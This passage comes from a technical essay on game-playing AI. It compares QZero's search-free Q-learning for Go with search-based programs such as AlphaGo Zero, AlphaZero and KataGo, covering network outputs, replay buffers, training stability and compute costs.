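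The match alone cannot show this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different training method. For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the moves and results of human games, then gave it the same search. The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues also tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

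| | Human-trained network | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

On this scale, rating every position as even gives an error of 0.25. The self-taught network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network but predicted winners more accurately. (Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network predicted results better, but the errors they list show the opposite.) The self-taught network chose the professional's move about half the time without having seen a human game. During training it rediscovered several standard professional corner sequences, and later it played its own variations more often.

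Imitating people is a worse way to learn Go than self-play with search, at least with the data available. The human-trained network learned from 160,000 mostly amateur games, while AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games against opponents that kept getting stronger. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious combination, starting with human games and then continuing with self-play.

AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but started from human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs and rollouts. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games does not limit a program to human level. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human knowledge may have held Master back, but the inputs, the rollouts or the amount of training could also explain the difference.

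For someone building a program today, Jang recommends starting with human games or the games of an existing program. These games quickly give the value function a sound basis, and good early results make bugs elsewhere in the system easier to find. His own program became strong by training against KataGo, and at the time of the interview he was still testing whether it could learn from scratch. Human games save time at the start, but there is no good evidence that they make the finished player stronger or weaker.

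### What AlphaZero simplified

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) appeared two months after AlphaGo Zero and presented AlphaZero as a simpler and more general version of it. AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi can end in a draw. It does not use the board's symmetries, even in Go. Its search settings are the same for all three games, apart from the amount of noise in the priors, whereas AlphaGo Zero's were tuned for Go.

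AlphaZero also dropped the 55% test. It continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to play the next games. This removes a safeguard, since a bad update immediately affects the training data, but it also removes the delay of testing each new version before using it.

In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so none of the features AlphaZero had dropped was essential for superhuman play. But AlphaZero trained on twice as many positions (about 2.9 billion compared with 1.4 billion), and an equally strong program would win 60 or more games about 3% of the time, so the result does not show that dropping those features made the program stronger.

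## Choosing between one Q network and separate policy and value outputs

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's two outputs, a policy and a value. QZero's network outputs only action values, one for each of the 362 moves. Liu and Wang argue that having both a policy network and a value network "involves redundancy of information". That depends on how the program uses the outputs.

### Four ways to choose a move

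Suppose Black has 250 legal moves. A Q network evaluates the board once, and Black plays the move with the highest value. A policy output also needs one evaluation, but it doesn't estimate who is winning. A state-value network estimates who is winning, but the program has to evaluate all 250 resulting positions to choose a move.

| What the program uses | Network evaluations per move | What it gets |
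|---|---|---|
| Policy output | 1 | A probability for every move |
| Q network | 1 | An estimated result for every move |
| State values | 250 | An estimated result for every move |
| AlphaGo Zero's search | Up to 1,600 | Visit counts and average results for the moves it tried |

A chess experiment gives some idea of how much the extra evaluations help. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the trained networks of AlphaZero and of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each network played with its policy output alone, with state values one move ahead, and with a search of 400 simulations.

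| Method | AlphaZero: rating | AlphaZero: time per move | Leela: rating | Leela: time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output | 1777 | 4.5 ms | 2292 | 4.3 ms |
| State values, one move ahead | 1992 | 127 ms | 2418 | 117 ms |
| Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 293 ms | 2858 | 116 ms |

In both programs, choosing moves by state value worked better than using the policy output but took almost 30 times as long, because the program evaluated about 30 positions one after another. Leela's search was another 440 points stronger than choosing by state value and took no longer. Evaluating the positions in one batch would save time but not computation. Go would require about eight times as many evaluations per move, because it has about eight times as many legal moves as chess.

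A Q network avoids this problem, but its task is harder. By the time a state-value network evaluates a move, the simulator has already placed the stone and removed any captured group. A Q network has to work out the effect of all 362 moves from the current board. *Neurohex* (2016) described this idea before QZero, in a Hex program whose network gives a value for every cell at once, with the values of occupied cells ignored.

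### What one stored position teaches

A stored move in QZero trains only one of the 362 outputs, while AlphaGo Zero's search provides a target for all 362 move probabilities. The game's result provides the target for AlphaGo Zero's value output.

AlphaGo Zero uses about 1,600 evaluations to produce those 363 targets, or 0.23 targets per evaluation. QZero uses one evaluation to choose a move and another to compute that move's target, or 0.5 targets per evaluation. It recomputes the target whenever it trains on the move again. By this count, Q-learning gets more targets from the same amount of computation. But QZero looks only one move ahead to compute each target, so each is probably less useful than a search target.

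The outputs without a target still change, because all 362 share the same network body. This helps when the network has learned about similar moves elsewhere, but the stored record contains nothing to check the new values against. QZero tends to play moves it overrates, which produces evidence of the error, but it rarely plays moves it underrates. At QZero's temperature of 0.081, a move that the network values 0.5 too low is about 480 times less likely to be played than an equally good move with the right value. Liu and Wang set a minimum probability of 3 in 100,000 for each move, so QZero tries such moves occasionally, though hardly ever twice in the same position.

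A builder can look for this problem without playing extra games. For a sample of positions, the simulator makes every legal move, and the network evaluates each resulting position. If the outputs are consistent, Q(s,a) should be close to −max Q(s′,a′) for every move that doesn't end the game. Large gaps, mainly for moves the program seldom plays, suggest that those outputs have had too little training. The test can't detect an error that both evaluations share.

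### When one output can replace two

Plaat calls policy and value "intimately related", because good moves have high values. With QZero's softmax policy, the relation is exact:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a)

Here V(s) is α log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α), the smooth maximum that also appears in QZero's targets. The action values determine both the policy and V, and the policy and V together determine the action values. Both forms contain 362 free numbers, because the policy's 362 probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 361, and the state value adds one more.

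So Liu and Wang are right about a program whose policy is the softmax of its action values. Using a single Q output also prevents the policy and value from disagreeing. In one of the tests described earlier, AlphaZero's policy output favored a winning move while its value output predicted a loss.

AlphaGo Zero's search instead uses the policy output to choose which moves to explore first. A move may be worth exploring because its value is uncertain, even if the current estimate is low. The softmax of a Q function gives such a move almost no probability.

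Dropping an output also saves very little computation, because AlphaGo Zero's two outputs already share one body. QZero's final layer has about 260,000 weights, while the rest of the network has over 22 million.

### Soft Q-learning as a policy gradient

Liu and Wang base their choice partly on a theoretical result. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) showed that the two methods can make the same average change to a network's weights, even though a policy gradient makes successful moves more likely, while Q-learning trains the network to predict the value of each move.

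The proof starts from the squared error for one move, ½(Q − y)², where y is the target. Its gradient is the error, Q − y, times the gradient of Q. The equation above splits the gradient of Q into a part from V and a part from α log π. Averaging over the moves that the current policy would play gives

average gradient = −α ∇(J) + ∇ ½(V − V̂)²

where J is the policy's average target plus its entropy bonus. V̂ is the same quantity, which the second term treats as a fixed number. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first term improves the policy and the second corrects the state value. Schulman and colleagues use a penalty for departing from a reference policy instead of an entropy bonus. If the reference makes all moves equally likely, the two differ only by a constant. The algebra also treats y as fixed, so it still works when y contains the opponent's value with a minus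 sign.

In the small endgame, for example, suppose α is 1 and the targets are +1 for taking the point and 0 for passing, as they are against an opponent who flips a coin. Both Q values start at zero, so the policy chooses each move half the time.

| Average change, before multiplying by the learning rate | Q(take) | Q(pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correction to the state value | +0.25 | +0.25 |
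| Both together | +0.50 | 0 |
| Q-learning, with moves from the current policy | +0.50 | 0 |
| Q-learning, with old games in which Black took the point 10% of the time | +0.10 | 0 |

The policy gradient makes taking the point more likely. The other correction raises both values, because the position is better than the network estimated. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that a policy gradient alone can't determine this correction, since adding the same number to every action value leaves the policy unchanged.

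### Why equal gradients do not mean equal results

The last row of the table breaks one of the conditions. The old games contain few examples of taking the point, so the gap between the two values grows only a fifth as fast. QZero trains on 150 million stored moves, many from earlier versions of its policy, so its updates don't match the policy gradient of its current policy. If the values were stored in a table, this would only slow learning, provided the old games include every move. But a network can't fit every position exactly, and it will tend to be most accurate on the moves that are most common in the buffer.

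The equivalence also holds only on average and only after training to optimality. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) describes the methods as yielding the same result "in expectation, and trained to optimality". QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, so it had not met the second condition.

The match also requires the correction to the state value to have 1/α times the weight of the policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues used α = 0.01 on Atari games, which gives a weight of 100, while the policy-gradient method they started from normally uses 0.5. At 100, both Q-learning and the policy-gradient method became unstable. When both used the usual weight, their learning curves were almost identical in most games. The Q-learning network had separate policy and value outputs, which were combined into Q values, so the experiment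 supports the match between the two update rules but doesn't compare a one-output network with a two-output network.

On a scale where a half-point win is worth 1, QZero's temperature is about 0.015 and the weight is about 66. QZero trained successfully anyway, so a high weight doesn't always prevent learning. But it does affect what the network learns first. Suppose two moves are worth 6.0 and 5.9:

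| Network's values for the two moves | Squared error per move | Ranks them correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.95 and 5.95 | 0.0025 | No |
| 5.0 and 4.9 | 1 | Yes |

Q-learning's squared error is 400 times lower for the first network, although the second plays better. The loss for a policy output trained on search probabilities would be lower for the second. In practice, a Q network may still rank moves well when its values are poor, and Schulman and colleagues were partly trying to explain why Q-learning can work with very inaccurate values. Even when two formulas describe the same information, a network of limited size can make different mistakes with each.

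### What happens when the outputs share a network

AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks, and Silver and colleagues tested replacing them with one shared network. They trained separate and shared networks, each in both AlphaGo's older design and the new residual one, on the same self-play games from AlphaGo Zero. The four versions then played using AlphaGo Zero's search at 5 seconds per move.

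Sharing one network between the policy and value outputs made it slightly less accurate at predicting professional moves, but reduced the error in predicting winners and added about 600 Elo points. Part of the gain came from speed, since one evaluation replaced two. Silver and colleagues think the more important reason is that learning both tasks pushes the network towards features useful for each.

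This is good evidence for sharing a body, but none of the four networks output action values. It may even be weak evidence against QZero's simplification, because if predicting moves helps a network judge positions, removing the policy output loses that benefit. KataGo's extra targets also made training faster.

AlphaGo's earlier results also suggest that policy and value are not interchangeable. Its search worked better with the human-trained policy than with the stronger self-play one. If a policy's only purpose were to choose the best move, the stronger one should have been better for search too. A Q network could imitate the broader human policy with a higher temperature during search, but this spreads probability according to value alone, so it can't pick out the low-valued moves that are worth checking.

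### Adding action values to a search

A network can also output action values alongside the policy and value. Gao, Müller and Hayward did this for Hex on a 13 by 13 board in *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. AlphaGo Zero's network has only the policy and value outputs, so the search has to run it on each new position to get that position's value. With the third output, evaluating one position also gives an estimate for every position one move later. The search can use those stored estimates and run the network again only on positions it visits often, by default after 10 visits.

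Training the third output was harder, because each stored game shows the result of only one move per position. Gao and colleagues got more targets by using the rule that every move in a lost position loses, so a loss gives a target for all of them. If a position is won, at least one move wins, but the record doesn't show whether the others do. Labelling moves this way is exact only under perfect play. In real games, a player may lose from a position that another move would have won, and the method then labels that winning move as a loss. Gao and colleagues also penalised the network when its state value differed from its best action value.

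They trained networks with two and three outputs on about a million examples from an existing program's self-play games. The third output predicted results about as accurately as the state-value output of the two-output network, and both networks took about a millisecond per evaluation. Each network then played the 2017 Computer Olympiad champion, MoHex-CNN, with 10 seconds per move.

| Program | Games won against MoHex-CNN | Time per simulation |
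|---|---|---|
| Three outputs | 73.5% | 0.3 ms |
| Two outputs, network run on every new position | 61.8% | 1.8 ms |

The three-output program won mainly because it could run about six times as many simulations. It also won 64.1% of its games against the two-output one.

Gao and colleagues then tried averaging the state value with the best action value. If the two outputs were fully redundant, this would make no difference. The averaged version won 58.2% of its games against the original, but its win rate against MoHex-CNN fell to 68.8%, so it is unclear whether the averaged version was stronger. The networks learned from a fixed set of games. Gao and colleagues left testing whether the advantage lasts when the program keeps training on its own to future work.

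### Action values, state values or moves

Ruoss and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of training targets, though they studied chess and used no self-play. They took positions from human games and had Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained separate 9-million-parameter networks to predict the value of a move, the value of a position, and Stockfish's best move. In a tournament, the two value-based programs compared all legal moves, while the third played the move it predicted.

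| Training target | Rating with data from the same games | Rating with 40 million examples each |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

(The ratings are relative to the best-move program in each column.)

Action values do far better in the first column because each position has about 30 legal moves, and so provides about 30 action values for every state value. The advantage disappears when the numbers of examples are equal. Action values are therefore useful when something can label every move with little compute. Stockfish could do that here, but QZero gets a target only for the move it played.

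The third program was at a disadvantage because its training target identified only the best move, not whether the second-best was almost as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on probabilities for all moves would largely close the gap, and AlphaGo Zero's search provides targets of that kind. The value-based programs also used about 30 evaluations per move, because even the action-value network took one move at a time as part of its input. QZero's network has to produce all its values in a single pass, and this experiment doesn't show how much that reduces accuracy.

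The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people online. Because it chose moves by value alone, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game when many moves had a winning chance close to 100%. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. QZero's bonus for the winning margin should reduce this problem, because it gives winning moves different values.

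*Stop Regressing* (2024) changed how a search-free player's action-value network learns. The network predicts which of many narrow ranges contains the value, and training gives some credit for neighbouring ranges. On chess puzzles, this closed the gap to AlphaZero running 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues found that a network trained this way chose Stockfish's best move 61.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for one trained with squared error. QZero uses squared error, so this is a promising change to try.

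Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the earlier grandmaster-level networks with 30 times less computation by designing the network around the chessboard. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network that was trained by self-play with search but reaches grandmaster level using only its policy output, without search. The best-move program's weakness therefore probably came more from its training data and small size than from its type of output.

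### Descent: state values and minimax

QZero drops the search and keeps action values. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) makes the opposite simplification with its program Athénan, which searches heavily during training but learns only state values and has no policy output.

Its search, called Descent, starts from the current position and follows the move that looks best for each player in turn. At each new position, it evaluates all the positions one move later in a single batch. It continues until the game ends, then passes the values back up the tree and starts again. Like traditional chess programs, it uses minimax, which passes back the value of the best move instead of an average. In the earlier hand-worked search, minimax would have lowered move A to −0.6 as soon as it found the trap. But a single wrong evaluation can mislead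 minimax because no averaging dilutes the error.

Descent also gets more training data from each search. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) contrasts it with Polygames, an AlphaZero-style program that trains its value output on the final result and gets one target per search. Descent trains on the minimax values of positions throughout the tree, including many that never occurred in the game. These extra targets give state values some of the advantage that action values had in the chess experiment, where every position provided many labels.

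Cohen-Solal reports that Athénan consistently beat ExIt, a leading self-play method that also starts without prior knowledge, and surpassed the state of the art in Hex, Othello and Arimaa. Athénan also rewards quick wins and large scores, marks positions it has solved, and uses a new rule for choosing moves. Each of these improved its play, so dropping the policy output doesn't explain all of its success. Athénan has lost to Polygames at Hex and Havannah, though Polygames trained on 100 GPUs and Athénan on one.

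Full-size Go would be harder for this method because it would have to evaluate about 250 successors for each new position. AlphaGo Zero's search needs only one evaluation per new position and uses its policy output to skip most moves. A network that outputs all the action values at once could avoid much of the extra computation, as Gao and colleagues' third output did for MCTS.

### Which design to choose

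A single Q network is the best fit when the program can't look ahead because it has no usable model of the game, or when it has to learn from a large store of old moves. It also plays quickly and estimates the result of every move, which helps a builder find out why it made a mistake.

For the strongest Go program, policy and value outputs with search are the safer choice. Every superhuman Go program described so far uses them, and after training the program can still choose moves quickly from the policy output without search. If running the network takes most of the search time, adding action values as a third output is worth trying. State values alone make more sense in games with few legal moves, or where the hardware can evaluate all the positions that follow from those moves together.

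It is still unclear whether one output or two works better without search. Liu and Wang did not train a version of QZero with separate policy and value outputs. KLENT, the search-free method described earlier, has a separate policy output, but it differs from QZero in too many other ways for a fair comparison. A better test would be to train both designs with the same network body and the same amount of self-play, then compare their strength and how well they rank moves they rarely play.

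## Running the training without search, and what it costs

QZero trained on one machine with seven RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards (GPUs), a model made for gaming PCs. Liu and Wang split the work among four kinds of process that ran at the same time. *Actors* play the current network against itself and send every move to the replay buffer. The *buffer* is a queue in which each new move pushes out the oldest. The *learner* repeatedly draws 1,536 moves at random from the buffer, computes their targets and adjusts the network. It saves new weights every 15 seconds, and the actors load the latest ones every five minutes. *Evaluators* play the latest network against earlier versions to check that it is still improving.

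One GPU ran the self-play actors and the other six trained the network. Programs that search use most of their GPUs for self-play instead. Tian, in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, reports that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, used up to 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for training. For each move, ELF OpenGo ran 1,600 simulations, while QZero evaluates the board once.

By a rough count, QZero's split of six cards for training and one for play makes sense. Training on one stored move takes about as much computation as four network evaluations, three for the update and one for the target. If all the cards are equally fast, the six can train on 1.5 moves for every move the seventh plays. The learner would then use each move once or twice before it leaves the buffer, or more often if the Go simulator slows down the actors.

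### How a collapse looks from outside

QZero's network has one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. This is AlphaGo Zero's design without the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers. Liu and Wang don't explain why they removed these layers. One possible reason is that normalisation often uses averages over a training batch, which can differ from the averages the network uses during play. In Q-learning, this mismatch would directly affect the training targets.

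Without normalisation, the signals can grow or shrink towards zero from block to block. Just before QZero's last layer, a *rectifier* replaces every negative number with zero. If all 722 numbers are negative for every board, the last layer receives only zeros and always gives the same output. Training then can't repair the earlier layers, because no error signal passes back through the rectifier. This could explain QZero's three failed starts, which never recovered, but Liu and Wang did not report a cause.

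The training error stayed low in those runs, so a low error is not good evidence that training is working. A better check is to measure, on a fixed set of varied boards, how much the network's outputs differ between boards and what share of activations are nonzero after the last rectifier.

Low error can mislead in working programs too. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that used training error to decide when a larger network should replace a smaller one. It promoted a larger network that was about 270 Elo points weaker than the smaller one and had lower error partly because it had trained longer on the same games. Braun now uses match results to decide when to promote the larger network.

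QZero's large batches and slow target network help keep errors in the network's value estimates from growing. After ignition, only the last move of each game carries a real result, so with 300-move games a batch of 1,536 contains about five, while a batch of 256 would usually contain one or none. All the other targets come from the target network. Liu and Wang raised its averaging coefficient from 0.995 to 0.999 during training, so that it followed changes over about 1,000 steps instead of 200. If the target network follows too closely, an error in the main network quickly enters its own targets and can grow, usually making values for the same boards swing up and down or drift steadily. A target network that follows too slowly keeps training stable, but real results take longer to affect the values of opening positions.

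### What a temperature of 0.081 does

The temperature α controls how often QZero plays a move with a slightly lower estimated value. It is easiest to understand in terms of winning chances. The reward for a half-point win is 10.70 higher than for a half-point loss, so in a close game each percentage point of winning chance adds 0.107 to the expected reward.

| Cost of the move in winning chance | Probability compared with the best move |
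|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 27% |
| 2 points | 7% |
| 5 points | 0.14% |
| 10 points | 0.0002% |

Liu and Wang describe a typical training game as highly random. This is because Go often offers many moves of nearly equal value. If one move is best and 50 others are each one percentage point worse, QZero plays the best move only 7% of the time. Early in training, the network assigns similar values to all moves and plays almost uniformly at random. As it learns to tell moves apart, its games become less random without any change to α.

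The minimum probability of 3 in 100,000 applies to moves that seem to reduce the chance of winning by more than about eight percentage points. With 250 legal moves, the combined chance of playing a move because of this minimum is at most 0.75% per turn, or about two arbitrary moves in a 300-move game. This is enough to keep testing openings, since the minimum alone makes any given first move come up about 15 times in 500,000 games. It does little for a rare position in the middle game, where the network has to rely on what it learned from similar positions.

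Liu and Wang did not tune α. They argue that a very low value wastes games repeating what the program has already learned, while a very high one adds so much noise that the useful signal is lost. They recommend finding the best value before a long run. A builder can check whether play is narrowing by counting the different openings in the buffer, treating rotations and reflections as the same.

In ELF OpenGo, Tian found that once the network had reached the limit of what it could learn, new versions became very similar to one another. Their nearly identical games filled the buffer, and the network started to overfit. Braun prevents this in chess by starting about half the games after a few random moves and the other half from stored positions where promising moves have not been tried.

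### Why old, noisy games are still useful

QZero can learn from random or outdated moves because its one-step targets don't depend on how the rest of the old game went. A program that imitated those moves would learn to play just as randomly.

Noisy games also teach the network how to handle positions that perfect players would never reach. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang compares this to a self-driving car, which can't learn how to get back on the road after drifting off it if it is trained only on perfect driving. He wants stored data to cover the positions the program is likely to reach, plus a margin around them. When the data strays too far from current play, the network uses its limited capacity on positions that will never come up.

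He tested a related idea in his own program by picking old positions at random and searching them again with the current network. This worked moderately well and kept the GPUs busy, but it had the same problem of wasted capacity. According to Jang, much of reinforcement learning has moved towards fresh data because training on it is more stable.

The size of QZero's buffer is a compromise between variety and freshness. It first held 300 million moves, but Liu and Wang halved it to 150 million because the oldest data was getting stale. At 300 moves per game, that is about 500,000 games, the same number AlphaGo Zero trained on at any one time. Storage was another limit, since even with only two planes per position, the 150 million positions take up about 108 gigabytes at one byte per number.

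The age of the data depends on how fast the actors play, which Liu and Wang don't report. At 1,000 moves per second, 150 million moves would cover the last 42 hours. To check for staleness, a builder can measure the network's error separately on the newest games and on the whole buffer. If the error is clearly higher on the newest games, the network is fitting older games at the expense of current ones.

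A buffer that is too small can also reinforce a network's mistakes. At one stage ELF OpenGo's network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and lost many games. Those losses filled the buffer and made the overestimate look correct. Tian calls a large replay buffer the key to avoiding this. QZero plays until both players pass or the game reaches the move limit, so a wrong value estimate can't end a game early.

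Drawing at random from a large buffer also makes it unlikely that a batch contains many moves from the same game. With 500,000 games in the buffer, nearly all of the 1,536 moves in a QZero batch come from different games. Tian found that when the batches in ELF OpenGo were strongly correlated, training succeeded only about a third of the time.

### Checking that the program has not forgotten

A self-play program can learn to beat its latest version while losing the ability to beat an older one. To check for this, QZero's evaluators play the latest network against versions from its whole history. For each old version, they calculate the share of the last ten games that the latest network won. Liu and Wang plot the sum of these shares over time. The line was almost straight, which they take as a sign of steady improvement.

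The rising total is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because it also rises as more versions join the pool. A network that had stopped improving would still score about 50% against each new copy of itself, so the line would stay straight but climb more slowly. The average score against versions from exactly one week earlier would be easier to interpret. Forgetting would show up as scores below 50% against a group of neighbouring old versions. A single low score is little evidence of forgetting, since two equal players often split ten games 3 to 7.

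The evaluators only monitor training and cannot block a bad update. In KataGo, Wu kept a safeguard that lets a new network generate games only if it wins at least 100 of 200 test games. Such tests take time, however. Tian reports that after one day, a version of ELF OpenGo that trained without pausing for them won 100 games to 0 against a version that paused.

### Changing the settings during the run

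Training took about five months. Liu and Wang changed the settings often in the first two months and kept them fixed for the last three. They had no spare cards for parallel experiments, so they tried changes one after another, sometimes restarting from scratch and sometimes continuing from the latest saved network. They lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000004 over the whole run.

Changing settings during the run makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. A change at week six acts on a network that earlier settings have already shaped, and the program would probably have improved that week anyway. The final list of settings is also not enough to repeat the run.

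Running everything at once also makes problems harder to find. In *AutoGo*, the code for his rebuild, Jang advises alternating between playing games and training at first, and running them together only when that works. Alternating lets a builder stop after each stage and see which one went wrong.

### How KataGo made search cheaper

KataGo is the obvious comparison for QZero because it also starts from random play but uses search. Wu measured what each of KataGo's main improvements contributes by removing them one at a time in runs of about two days.

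| Improvement | Training needed without it | Usable without search? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches | 1.37 times | No |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves | 1.25 times | No |
| Sharing information across the board | 1.60 times | Yes |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | Probably |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame adjustments | 1.55 times | Yes |

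KataGo mixes quick and deep searches because each game gives only one result, however long the searches take. Quick searches therefore give the value output more results to learn from in the same computing time, but the policy output needs searches deep enough to correct it. KataGo searches 600 to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its moves and trains only on those moves. It searches 100 to 200 positions on the rest.

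Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo adds noise so that the search tries unusual moves. It also guarantees those moves a minimum number of visits, in case a good one looks bad at first. Afterwards it removes the extra visits from the training target unless the move turned out well. KataGo also feeds averages and maximums over the whole board back into the network, so a fight in one corner can affect how the network evaluates another corner.

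The six factors multiply to about 9.1, which Wu thinks is an underestimate. KataGo also began with a network of six small blocks and moved up to the full 20-block size only after a week. By Wu's measure, the small network takes about 24 times less compute to run. QZero could also have started with a small network, but it used a full-size one even for its first random games.

Not all of this carries over to other games. Braun tried mixing quick and full searches in chess and dropped it. The quick searches took up 43% of the search work, but the program didn't use their results as main training targets. Chess games are shorter, so game results were already less scarce.

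### QZero's bill against KataGo's

| Program | Hardware | Time | GPU-days or TPU-days | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QZero | 7 RTX 2080 Ti GPUs | 5 months | About 1,050 | Strong amateur, without search |
| KataGo | Up to 28 V100 GPUs | 19 days | About 510 | Superhuman, with search |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | About 27,000 | Superhuman, with search |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for training | Several days | About 15,000 | Superhuman, with search |

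(TPUs are Google's own AI chips. Wu's figure for AlphaZero counts the 5,000 that generated games.)

KataGo trained long enough to surpass ELF OpenGo's final model. The paper *ELF OpenGo* reports that the program won all 20 games against top professionals, and Tian notes that an earlier prototype played those games. So KataGo became far stronger than QZero with half as many GPU-days.

KataGo's V100s were faster than QZero's RTX 2080 Tis, though. If a V100 does twice as much work as an RTX 2080 Ti, which probably favors QZero, KataGo's run would take about 1,020 GPU-days on QZero's cards, or about 1,580 without the Go-specific help. QZero's total includes two months of experiments, while KataGo's covers only the final run. Without those experiments, QZero's total is about 630 GPU-days. After these adjustments, KataGo's run takes 2.5 times as much GPU time as QZero's, but it produces a superhuman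 player.

A fairer comparison is with the compute KataGo needs to reach QZero's level. In a post for the trading firm Jane Street, KataGo's author wrote that a few GPUs could reach amateur dan level, the range of skilled amateurs, in as little as a day or two. KataGo's project page gives a few days on a few strong GPUs for high amateur dan. If that means four GPUs for five days, the total is 20 GPU-days.

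| Assumption about KataGo | Days on QZero's cards |
|---|---|
| Four V100s for five days | 40 |
| Without Go-specific help | 62 |
| Without any of the six improvements | 364 |

Even the last figure is well below QZero's 630. However, the six factors come from runs that reached professional strength, and KataGo's advantage was larger earlier in training. According to the Jane Street post, it was almost 100 times over Leela Zero, a volunteer-run copy of AlphaGo Zero, for some early parts of training. Bugs slowed Leela Zero at that stage, so this figure overstates the benefit of KataGo's methods. But if an untuned search program needed even 20 times as much training as KataGo, it would take about 800 days on QZero's cards.

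KataGo's levels also include search during play, while QZero's rank does not. Braun's chess program, for example, rates 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. A KataGo network that plays at high dan level with search would be weaker without it, so the real gap in training compute is smaller than the table suggests.

Liu and Wang call QZero compute-efficient and stress that it used a fraction of the resources of AlphaGo and its successors. This is true of AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, though both also became much stronger. The difference is less striking for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. A table in Jang's tutorial, also called *AutoGo*, lists 40,000 GPU- or TPU-hours for that program without giving a source, which is about 1,670 GPU- or TPU-days on older hardware. The claim is false for KataGo. QZero shows that training without search can be done with a manageable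 amount of compute, but a well-tuned search program reaches a similar level with much less.

### What small budgets buy in 2026

Two recent rebuilds show how cheap training with search has become. Jang's tutorial gives a preliminary figure of 3,000 GPU-hours, or 125 GPU-days, for his Go program. He received about $10,000 in donated computing and spent roughly $4,000 on exploration and $3,000 on the final run. His current code page reports a 77% win rate against a recent KataGo release. But the program he put online learned by playing against KataGo, so its price excludes the cost of training KataGo and is a poor guide to the cost of starting from random play.

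Braun's chess program did start from random weights. It trained for 2.5 days on eight RTX 4070 SUPER cards, or 20 GPU-days. The rental cost $43.20, which covers the final run but not the experiments that led to it. Chess is also less demanding than Go. Its games last about 104 moves, counting both sides, and Braun's network is less than a third the size of QZero's.

Braun paid about nine cents per GPU-hour. At that price, QZero's five months of training would cost about $2,300, so time is a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money.

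### Learning or search?

Liu and Wang do not settle whether learning or search makes better use of computation. QZero puts into training the computation that AlphaGo put into search, and they suggest the two might even be equally effective, with strength depending only on the total computation.

They consider it indisputable that QZero needs less data, but that depends on what counts as data. KataGo played 4.2 million games. At 300 moves per game, QZero would pass that number if its actors averaged 100 moves per second over the five months. Tian's estimate of how long one GPU would take to generate AlphaGo Zero's games implies that the GPU could run about 4,000 evaluations per second for a network of the same size. Unless the simulator was very slow, QZero probably played more games than KataGo. It needs less data only if every position a search examines also counts as data.

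Tian argues for search because look-ahead is how "new knowledge is created". In tests with the finished ELF OpenGo network, White won about 85% of games when given twice as much search, and Black won about 65%. These tests show that search improves play, but not that it is the best use of training compute. More search per move also means fewer games for the same compute. When Wu fixed KataGo's search at 600 simulations for every move, the network had so little data that it overfitted badly until he doubled the number of stored examples.

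To settle the question, someone would have to train both kinds of program with the same network body, inputs, simulator and GPUs, and tune each with equal effort. One would use Q-learning and the other search, ideally at several depths. Networks saved after 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-days, counting all computation for self-play and training, would then play each other, once without search and once with equal thinking time. The comparison needs several stages because Q-learning might lead early, when the values are still random and search is mostly wasted, and fall behind later.

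Three runs of each kind at QZero's scale would take 6,300 GPU-days, or about $13,600 at Braun's price. Starting on a 9 by 9 board would cost less and would show whether the difference is large enough to justify the full-size test.

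## Measuring how strong the player is

Training costs only mean something next to the strength of the finished player. Go researchers usually state strength as an Elo rating, on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula gives A's chance of winning as

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

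It also works in reverse. If A wins a share p of the games, A's lead is

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

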